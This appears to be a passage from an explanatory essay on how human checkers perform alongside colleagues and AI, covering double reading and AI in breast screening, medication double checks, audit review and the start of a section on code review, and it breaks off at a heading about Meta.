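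An experiment on shared checking with AI needs at least four conditions: one person alone, two people, one person with AI, and two people with AI. Researchers would plant errors that the AI is known to miss, so that people cannot find them by copying the AI, and record how many each person finds. The table shows invented results for this experiment.

| Share of the AI's missed errors that each person finds | Without AI | With AI |
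|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 50% |
| Two people | 54% | 34% |

In this example, having a colleague lowers the share of these errors each person finds by 6 percentage points, and having the AI lowers a lone person's share by 10. If the two effects added up, each person in a pair with the AI would find 44%, but each finds 34%, a further drop of 10 points. Assuming independent misses, two people would together find about 79% of these errors without the AI and 56% with it. The experiments with one person and one machine could not reveal the further drop because none included a human colleague.

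The four conditions would show whether detection falls, but not why. To isolate loafing, researchers could give everyone the same AI comments and tell only half the participants that they will receive individual results. Both halves would have the same information, so a difference between them would come from motivation. Individual feedback counteracted loafing in the control-room experiments with human partners. In the data for *The Teammate Trap*, Nosratabadi (2026) describes a related experiment in which 400 people moderated online content. It varied how accountable participants were and whether the AI was presented as a tool or a teammate. Changing only the label keeps the quality of the advice the same, so it can isolate a social effect, although people may also trust a "teammate" more or less than a tool. The social effect may also differ between people. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports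 that loafing with AI depended on whether people perceived the AI as present and on how confident they were in their own knowledge.

Researchers could also tell people that an AI is checking the same work but hide its output. Without red squares or review comments to direct attention, a drop in detection would have to come from the belief that another checker exists. That belief could still be a good reason to do less if the AI is known to be reliable.

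In the clearest test, researchers would tell participants which types of error the AI checks for. Suppose Oskar knows that it checks for missing values but not for violations of the refund rule. If he relied on the AI sensibly, he would spend less effort only on missing values. If he also found fewer refund errors than he would without the AI, the quality of its advice could not justify the drop, because it gives no advice about refunds. The session should include refund errors from the start, to rule out lack of practice as an explanation.

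Testing whether AI changes the effect of having a colleague takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference between two groups. An experiment as precise as the circuit-board study would therefore need about 170 people, and more if the effect were smaller than the one Cymek and colleagues found.

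## Breast cancer screening with two readers and AI

Every day, professionals in breast screening programmes check the same images as their colleagues for rare signs of cancer, and some programmes now also use AI. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers, usually radiologists, separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). A reader who sees something suspicious recommends recalling the woman for further tests. If the readers disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides.

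Screening services follow different rules for their two readers, which makes it possible to compare the rules. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five British services. Four let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Three of the five sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other two sent every case that either reader had flagged.

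Screening is a good test of shared checking for two other reasons. Readers find cancer in only about five to nine of every 1,000 women, so a reader who skims will still be right nearly every time. Programmes also learn about many of their misses by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these were invisible at screening or had not yet developed, but Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

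### What a second radiologist adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screening examinations that a team of 13 radiologists double-read, with the second reader blinded to the first reader's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13% but added 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for each extra cancer. The programme had no arbitration and recalled any woman whom either reader flagged, which is the rule the joint detection formula assumes.

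The second readers were more likely to miss a cancer if the first readers had missed it. Another 162 women had interval cancers, and a separate check of the radiographers' opinions found six more cancers. If a quarter of the interval cancers were visible at screening, the first readers found about 83% of the visible cancers, and the second readers found about 64% of those the first readers missed. This falls between moderate and high dependence on Swain and Guttmann's scale. If all the interval cancers were visible, the second readers found only a third of the cancers the first readers missed, slightly fewer than high dependence would predict.

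These figures do not show whether the first readers read less carefully because they had a partner. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net, and every first reader in the series knew that a colleague would look too. The second reading added nothing only if the first readers would have found 698 cancers working alone, which would mean that having a partner made them miss about 12% of those cancers. Cymek's blinded image experiment was too small to exclude a loss of that size.

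### Seeing the first reader's decision

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 43 centres and 1.1 million women in England. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls a woman whom the first recalled | 69.8% | 74.7% |
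| Second reader recalls a woman whom the first cleared | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found by the first reader, per 1,000 women | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Cancers found after arbitration, per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

(The first two rows are estimates for women attending their first screening.)

Second readers were more likely to recall a woman when they could see that a colleague had already recalled her. If they had also skimmed the cases a colleague had cleared, they should have recalled fewer of those women, but their recall rate for them was the same with or without blinding. Readers who skimmed could still have recalled the usual number of women but chosen them badly, in which case they should have found fewer cancers. There was no sign of this, as second reading and arbitration raised the number of cancers found by 9% over the first reader's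 total where second readers were blinded, and by 10% where they were not.

Second readers may ignore a first reader's clearance because it gives them little new information, since first readers clear about 95% of women. In England, the harm from unblinded reading seems to be extra false alarms, because two readers who agree on a recall can bypass the arbitration that might have overturned it.

The centres, however, were not randomly assigned. First readers had no earlier decision to see, yet they also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison in which blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, and blinded reading also led to more biopsies of healthy women. Some of the extra detection may therefore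 have come from readers recalling more women rather than looking harder.

### Less time on mammograms that AI tags as normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of AI at 12 German screening sites. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The two radiologists reading each examination separately chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one of them used this viewer.

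The AI tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature displayed an alert in the viewer, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate with AI was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on all others, a difference that Eisemann and colleagues report as 43% less time. The median times were 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 for those without a tag or alert, and 99 for those that set off the safety net.

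This could be sensible triage, because a radiologist with limited time has good reason to spend it on the examinations that the AI did not rate normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI rated normal, and 1,659 among the other 105,848. At the mean reading times, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours per cancer found on the examinations rated normal, and about 1.2 hours per cancer found on the others.

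This defence is somewhat circular, because the low number of cancers in the first pile includes only those that somebody found. If radiologists skimmed that pile and missed cancers, skimming it would look even safer. Follow-up of interval cancers would help settle this, but the PRAIM results did not yet include it.

The reading times also do not show that the tag made anyone read faster. Examinations with nothing suspicious take less time anyway, since there is nothing to mark or measure. Eisemann and colleagues could not record times in the control group, so they could not compare similar examinations read with and without the tag. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives a rough benchmark from Norway, where radiologists without AI took a mean of 41 seconds and a median of 25 over all examinations. The German mean for normal-tagged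 examinations is close to the Norwegian mean for all examinations, and the German median is lower than the Norwegian one. But the two countries use different software, and the Norwegian figures exclude readings longer than ten minutes.

The AI also ran in the background on the control group's examinations, which allows a more direct comparison of what radiologists found in the examinations it rated normal.

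| Examinations the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group questioned these examinations as often as their colleagues did, which is evidence that they weren't skimming all of them. Yet they found little more than half as many cancers per examination. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is borderline statistically significant.

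Selection could also explain the difference. Radiologists could see the tag before choosing a viewer, and some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the others. The old software was better for studying suspicious images, because for part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged examination might therefore have switched viewers, which would have moved the examination, and any cancer in it, into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for the choice of viewer, but the counts in the table are unadjusted.

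### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the ones scored 10, about 7% of all examinations in the group. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

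*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

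| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Compared with double reading, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

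Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If double reading had missed 76 cancers that would have been diagnosed within two years, the difference in interval cancers should have been much larger. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening or never have harmed the woman, and some of the difference may be due to chance. All the extra cancers count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, so the rise probably overstates how many harmful misses the AI prevented.

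Lång and colleagues, who designed the MASAI trial, hoped that knowing the AI's risk score would make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high ones. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists in the AI group found six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000, and one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10.

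Nobody knows whether two radiologists without AI would have found more than six, because the trial did not run the AI on the control group's images. The team planned to store the images for reanalysis, so a later study could make this comparison. The trial did not measure reading times either. Radiologists who read a low-scoring examination knew that no colleague would read it afterwards, which might have made them more careful. The low score might have made them less careful. MASAI introduced single reading and the AI score together, so it cannot separate their effects.

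Radiologists were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of risk scores except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply obey the AI. A low score, unlike a high one, gives radiologists no mark to examine and reject. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the examinations that preceded the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues warn that if trials show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much over time.

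### Overruling an AI first reader

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a Strasbourg study of how radiologists treat an AI's opinion compared with a colleague's. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes around areas the first reader had marked as suspicious, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the boxes came from an AI or from one of five radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which.

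Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI than when it came from a human. In a model that took account of whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first opinion came from the AI or a human, and in 13.6% when they did not. This comparison seems to combine AI and human first readers, so it does not show that the AI label made the difference.

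Most of the corrections were rejections of false alarms, so these results are only limited evidence against complacency. Counting each breast separately and combining all first readers, the second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. A reader can dismiss a false alarm by judging a marked box, but has to search outside the boxes to find a missed cancer. Sossavi and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 cancers the AI had missed, so the experiment does not show that anyone searched harder after the AI.

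The AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the false alarms caused by large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those caused by harmless lumps. A model that accounts only for whether the first reader was right cannot adjust for how obvious an error was.

Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked but none that a radiologist had marked, which looks more like general distrust of the AI than good judgement. The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. More than a third of the women had cancer, so the second readers had far more reason to stay alert than they would in ordinary screening.

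### When the software marks nothing

Radiologists used software to mark suspicious areas long before current AI systems. Lång and colleagues report that this software, called computer-aided detection, raised false alarms and costs, and that screening programmes could not justify it. In one study they cite, by Fenton and others, detection of invasive cancers did not rise after the software was introduced, while detection of in situ cancers (those that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) rose by 34%, though this increase could have been due to chance.

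Besides false alarms, a missing mark, or prompt, can also do harm, because a reader may treat an unmarked area as clear. Newer software still carries this risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a study published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026 found that readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at fewer points in the images, and for less time. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study, which tracked the eye movements of ten experienced readers from the British screening programme.

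The fall in gaze shows a change in how readers searched, which the Strasbourg experiment could not show. It also shows how a second reader could fail to catch what the first missed. If two readers each found 71% of these cancers independently, they would find about 92% between them. If both saw the AI's wrong result and each found 39%, they would find about 63%, fewer than one reader without AI. The sample was only ten readers, and the calculation applies only to cancers that the AI misses.

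Correct AI support can also shift people's attention without reducing how much of the image they inspect. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists. According to the summary *Sharper screening*, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast when they had AI support, but covered as much of the image as they did without it. As in the circuit-board experiment, people who cover the same area may not give it the same attention.

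### Whether detection can rise while scrutiny falls

PRAIM suggests that AI can increase cancer detection even if it makes radiologists less careful. Among examinations rated normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. On the pessimistic assumption that careless reading explains the whole difference, it caused them to miss about 16 cancers, or 0.06 per 1,000 women screened with AI. The adjusted detection rate still rose by 1.0 per 1,000, and the lower bound of the confidence interval for that increase is 0.3.

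The safety net explains much of the gain. Radiologists accepted its alert in 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in saying that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. The other radiologist might have found some of them, and a radiologist who expects an alert after any serious mistake may search less carefully. The safety net would then be catching some errors that it had caused. The rise in the overall detection rate already reflects any effect of less careful searching, but the count of 204 does not.

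Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. On these figures, reading every normal-tagged examination carefully is a poor use of a radiologist's time, as long as the AI's misses remain as rare as they appear.

That condition may not last. When Kelly and colleagues ran an AI system in the background at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human readers did. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and adjusted the system, because an excess of flags is easy to see. If an AI began flagging too few women, the cancers it missed would be among the examinations tagged normal, where readers are least likely to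 find them, and might not come to light for years.

A programme could check for a decline by having radiologists read a random sample of AI-cleared examinations without seeing the tag. But radiologists in PRAIM's control group found only about two cancers in every 10,000 such examinations, so the sample would have to be very large unless the decline was drastic.

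## Medication double checks and financial audits

Hospitals that have two nurses check a medicine, and audit firms that have several people check a company's accounts, seldom find out which errors they missed, whereas breast screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers their readers missed. Most of the evidence from both hospitals and audit firms is observational. Much of the hospital data records whether nurses carried out a check, which is weak evidence of whether the check caught anything.

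### Independent and primed checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, neither person knows what the other found. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the example of a pharmacist who calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the doctor's order and only then compares the result with the syringe.

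In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that suggests the answer. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a hospital medication safety officer who contrasts asking "can you check this morphine?" with asking "what is this?" The first question names the drug, so the second nurse may read the label expecting to see morphine.

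Halligan and colleagues examined the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, and 63% required the checks to be independent. Only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence mattered. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered a separate survey, 4% thought staff always followed the policy, while a third chose "some of the time". These answers are impressions, since the officers do not check medicines on the wards themselves.

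### Watching nurses at work

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had trained observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure step by step. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of those doses (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes the study.

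The observers wrote down what each nurse gave and how, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer later compared these notes with the charts to find errors. The reviewer did not know which doses had been double-checked.

| Errors per 100 doses | Double check | No double check, or an incomplete one |
|---|---|---|
| Policy required a double check | 72 | 71 |
| Double check was optional | 29 | 37 |

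(One dose could involve several errors, and the count included departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, so most of these errors were not wrong drugs.)

Double-checking made no detectable difference to errors where it was mandatory. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The estimate is so imprecise because only 231 doses went without a complete check. Nurses may also skip a mandatory check for reasons that affect the risk of error, such as a simple dose or an emergency.

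When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure about something. But the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway, and the statistical adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences like this.

The study does not show that the nurses loafed, because it did not compare how carefully the same nurse worked alone and with a partner. Even a conscientious second nurse could miss an error because the first had told her what to expect. Cymek's unblinded image experiment is of little help in judging this effect, because every mark the partner made was correct, while a nurse who has picked up the wrong drug will prime her colleague with the wrong name.

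Other observers found that nurses skip some steps of a check far more often than others. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking policy at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but independently checked the dose calculation, the step that requires the most thought, only 30% of the time. A single compliance figure for the whole procedure would not have shown this gap.

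### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing an error and deciding to report it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) describes a 400-bed Australian hospital where incident reports recorded four medication errors in seven months of double checking and five in seven months of single checking. The Sydney observers saw, on average, more errors in every ten doses that required a double check than this hospital recorded in either seven-month period. The hospitals and definitions differed, but no plausible difference in nursing could explain a gap that large.

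Error reports can also be biased in favour of one policy. In an American trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the single-check group. The double-check group had fewer recorded errors, but one would expect that from the different counting methods even if both groups had made the same number of errors.

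A report might record that two nurses signed for a dose, but the signatures don't show whether the second nurse checked independently, already knew the first nurse's answer, or signed as a formality. Armitage read 991 drug error reports from a hospital in northern England for *Double checking medicines* (2008). Errors had occurred despite double checks, yet the hospital did not appear to have investigated how the checking had gone wrong.

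Direct observation has its own weaknesses. Nurses may be more careful when someone is watching, and observing a few thousand doses isn't enough to tell whether double checks prevent rare, catastrophic mistakes.

### Do two nurses find more errors?

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of medication double checks published by October 2018 and rated three as good. One measured only how often nurses complied with double-checking. In another, observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. The third was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses cared for a mannequin while researchers introduced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double check, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% without.

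The review correctly lists the simulation as showing no significant association, but this is easy to misread as evidence of no effect. With so few pairs, even a difference of 24 percentage points could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair because the double-check group handled insulin and the other group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

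An older trial on geriatric wards covered more than 129,000 doses and recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 without. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,200 doses to prevent one error. The trial relied on voluntary reports for some types of error, so the true benefit per dose could be larger. No study in the review measured harm to patients.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, compared the two methods. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours, checking medicines in which researchers had planted errors. They sometimes checked alone and sometimes double-checked, in random order.

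| | Errors found, single check | Errors found, independent double check | Expected from two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

(The last column applies the joint detection formula to the single-check rates.)

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the gain expected from two independent checkers. Experienced nurses came close to the full gain, while early-career nurses gained nothing. The trial's adjusted estimate of the overall improvement is 11%, somewhat smaller than the improvement calculated from the percentages in the table.

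The trial also measured loafing by comparing how many errors nurses found when checking alone and when checking first of two. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors alone than when they knew a colleague would check after them. This is stronger evidence of loafing than anything from the wards, because the same nurses worked under both conditions. In Cymek's experiments, by contrast, first inspectors did not slacken. The results may differ because junior nurses expect the second checker to know more than they do, while Cymek's participants had no reason to think their partners were better.

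The result for experience comes from splitting 82 nurses into two groups, so it needs repeating. Nurses in the simulation also had more than one opportunity to detect an error for every two doses, which would have kept them unusually alert. On a real ward, independent checks might work less well, or nurses might revert to primed checks.

### Relying on a colleague and deferring to a senior

Armitage also interviewed 40 health professionals, and 34 of them talked at length about double checking. They described deferring to authority, feeling less responsible, checking automatically and lacking time. Schwappach reports that nurses in other interview studies felt less responsible because they trusted the second person to find any mistakes. A medication safety officer in Halligan and colleagues' survey worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on her own.

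Deference can make a double check fail even when both nurses are paying attention. A junior nurse may notice that a dose looks high but say nothing because a senior colleague prepared it. In a study that Zhao and colleagues review, nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital described this reluctance to challenge senior colleagues. In the simulation with 43 pairs, some junior nurses left a senior nurse's error uncorrected. Telling a nurse to pay more attention would not help if she has already noticed the error.

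Hiding the first checker's identity might help, but Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* points out that wards usually have so few staff on duty that each nurse would know who the other was.

Some reliance on colleagues is deliberate. In one study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses. Dutch nurses said they weighed the risk of the medicine, the patient's condition and the difficulty of the calculation. Checking selectively is a sensible use of limited time if their judgements are good, but a nurse who is confident and wrong about a familiar drug will not ask for help.

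Nurses may also value double checks for emotional support. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured because a colleague's check lightened the burden of responsibility, and they suggest that this support may be worth something in itself. Feeling less responsible because a colleague is also checking could also be described as diffusion of responsibility, so a hospital that keeps double checks for this reason should make sure that the checks justify the reassurance.

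Some English hospitals are preparing to stop routine double checks. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to make single checks the default on six wards or services in three trusts, ahead of a randomised trial. A newly qualified or temporary nurse could ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, but would still prepare and check the medicine themselves. Targeted requests like this may explain why optional checks had better results in Sydney. The feasibility study has no randomised control group, so it can show whether wards can make the change but not whether patients remain as safe.

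### The chain of review in an audit

In a financial audit, an outside firm checks whether a company's accounts contain errors or fraud large enough to mislead their readers. A preparer, often a junior auditor, runs a test and records the result in a working paper. A reviewer, usually a more senior member of the same team, reads the working paper and asks questions. On some audits, including those of listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team then examines the most important judgements before the firm signs its report.

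Audit review is sequential and unblinded by design, and later reviewers mostly check a record of the work instead of repeating it. Suppose a junior auditor at the online shop with the faulty refund code picks 40 refunds and compares each with the price of the order. She finds no refund above the price and writes "no exceptions". Her manager sees a complete, tidy working paper and will approve it unless he asks whether any customer received two refunds, which her test could not detect.

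Preparers who expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes might work less carefully, as the early-career nurses seem to have done. Review could also make them work harder, because the manager knows who prepared each paper and may influence that person's pay and promotion. In the control-room experiments, expecting individual feedback largely removed loafing. But preparers could put that effort into what the manager can see, such as complete notes and cross-references, rather than into asking whether the test was the right one, so the working papers could improve while auditors detected fewer errors.

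### Joint audits by two firms

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and sign a single report. According to IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, France has since 1984 required joint audits for listed companies that publish consolidated accounts, and Denmark required them for all listed companies from 1930 to 2005.

In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) built a mathematical model of joint audits by one big firm and one small firm. Each firm can free-ride on evidence that the other pays for, which can leave the pair with less precise evidence than a single auditor would have gathered.

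A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose missing a serious error costs the auditors €100 million, each unit of evidence costs €1 million, and the chance of missing the error is 1/(1 + x) after x units. A firm that would bear a loss of L million euros keeps gathering evidence until

L/(1 + x)² = 1.

A single auditor that bears the whole €100 million loss from a missed error gathers nine units of evidence and has a 10% chance of missing the error. If two firms sign the report and split the loss, with the big firm bearing €64 million and the small firm €36 million, the big firm stops at seven units. The small firm would gather only five on its own, so it relies on the big firm's seven and gathers none. The chance of a miss rises to 12.5%.

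Splitting the liability equally would not solve the problem in this example. Each firm would be liable for €50 million, together they would stop at about six units, and the chance of a miss would be about 14%. Giving each firm its own part of the accounts could restore effort, but it would remove the second check unless the firms reviewed each other's work.

Studies of real joint audits have reached different conclusions, as Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* acknowledges. It highlights a 2012 study by Zerni and others, which found that Swedish companies with voluntary joint audits had better audit quality, both actual and perceived. Mazars is an audit firm that takes part in joint audits, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Companies that volunteer to pay two auditors may also be unusually keen to have accurate accounts, which could explain the better quality. The Swedish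 result therefore does not refute the free-riding model, which is about how much effort two particular firms make once they are appointed.

Forvis Mazars supports joint audits, but its *FAQs on joint audit* warns that free-riding can occur when one firm's share of the work is too small, mainly out of concern that this would raise fees. A firm with a very small share does little of the work itself and relies on the other firm for the rest.

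### Software that examines every transaction

Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions, but software can now scan all of them. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG uses AI to score millions of entries and flag unusual ones, while Deloitte uses it to review board minutes and complex contracts faster.

Scanning every transaction removes the risk of drawing a sample that happens to contain no errors. If one order in 500 at the online shop had excessive refunds, a random sample of 40 orders would include none of them about 92% of the time. A program that added up the refunds on every order would find them all if it had been given the correct rule. With the wrong rule, it would clear every order, including those with excessive refunds, and people who read "100% of transactions tested" might not look further.

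Auditors may then shift from finding unusual transactions to explaining them. If the software flags 3,000 entries and the team has time to investigate 100, the team still has to choose a sample, and it may close an item once the client gives a plausible explanation. An audit could therefore cover far more transactions while the auditors investigate each suspicious one less thoroughly. They could also use the time saved on routine tests to investigate more thoroughly than before. Nobody could tell which had happened from the number of transactions scanned.

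In 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed how large firms approve and monitor these tools. The British quality management standard requires firms to set objectives for how they obtain, maintain and use such technology. Yet according to Accountancy Age, the FRC found that firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. The firms therefore had no systematic way to demonstrate an improvement or notice a decline. The finding does not show that auditors have become less sceptical or that audits have become worse.

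The review noted that firms were using generative AI but did not examine it. Generative AI can write a persuasive summary of a contract, and a tired reviewer might find that summary harder to question than a list of flagged entries.

Separate FRC guidance from June 2025 requires auditors to document their use of AI tools in the audit file. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* explains that ultimate responsibility stays with the human auditor. These rules reduce the problem of many hands, because a firm cannot blame its software for a missed fraud. They do less to prevent diffusion of responsibility within the team, where the preparer, manager and partner may each assume another has questioned the tool's output.

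A firm could test for this by adding misstatements to a copy of a client's records and counting how many its teams find with and without the tool. It could also count how many flagged items the teams close without adequate evidence.

### Pressure, rank and routine

Both nurses and auditors check work under time pressure. In Sydney, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Nurses there were less likely to do mandatory checks when they used the electronic medication system, which required both nurses to log in. Software meant to document a check can evidently make people less willing to do it. Auditors have reporting deadlines and budgeted hours, which give them a similar reason to accept a colleague's conclusion instead of re-examining it.

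In an audit, the senior person normally reviews the junior's work, so corrections are expected, but on a ward, a junior nurse may have to check a senior's work, and a correction can feel like a challenge. An auditor is in a similar position when a test casts doubt on a partner's earlier decision.

Frequent checks can also turn into ritual. Fylan and colleagues cite research suggesting that nurses pay less attention to a check as repetition makes it automatic. A signature on a medicine chart and a reviewer's initials on a working paper show that someone completed a procedure, and managers can easily count both. Ritual checking is easier to detect on a ward, where an observer can see whether the second nurse recalculates the dose. Watching an audit manager read a working paper reveals almost nothing about how critically he is reading.

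Hospitals are also better placed than audit firms to measure whether their checks work. A nurse gives many doses in a shift, and researchers can compare each one with the doctor's order within hours. An audit firm signs one opinion a year on a client's accounts. A serious misstatement may stay hidden for years, and the people who checked the accounts may have moved on by the time it is found.

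## Code review before and after AI reviewers

Software companies keep far better records of checking than hospitals or audit firms do. The review tool logs whom the author asked to review a change, how long each reviewer looked at it, what they wrote and who approved it. A large company can also alter the process for a random half of its programmers and compare the results. But most studies of these records measure how people reviewed rather than which errors they missed.

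The programmer who opens a pull request, called the author, writes a title and description and often explains how they tested the change. The review tool highlights added and removed lines and shows the results of automatic tests. The author asks particular people or a whole team to review the change. Reviewers comment on specific lines, and the author replies or submits a new version, which can take several rounds. Once the change has the required approvals (one is enough at Meta), the author can merge it into the shared code.

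### Naming one person at Meta

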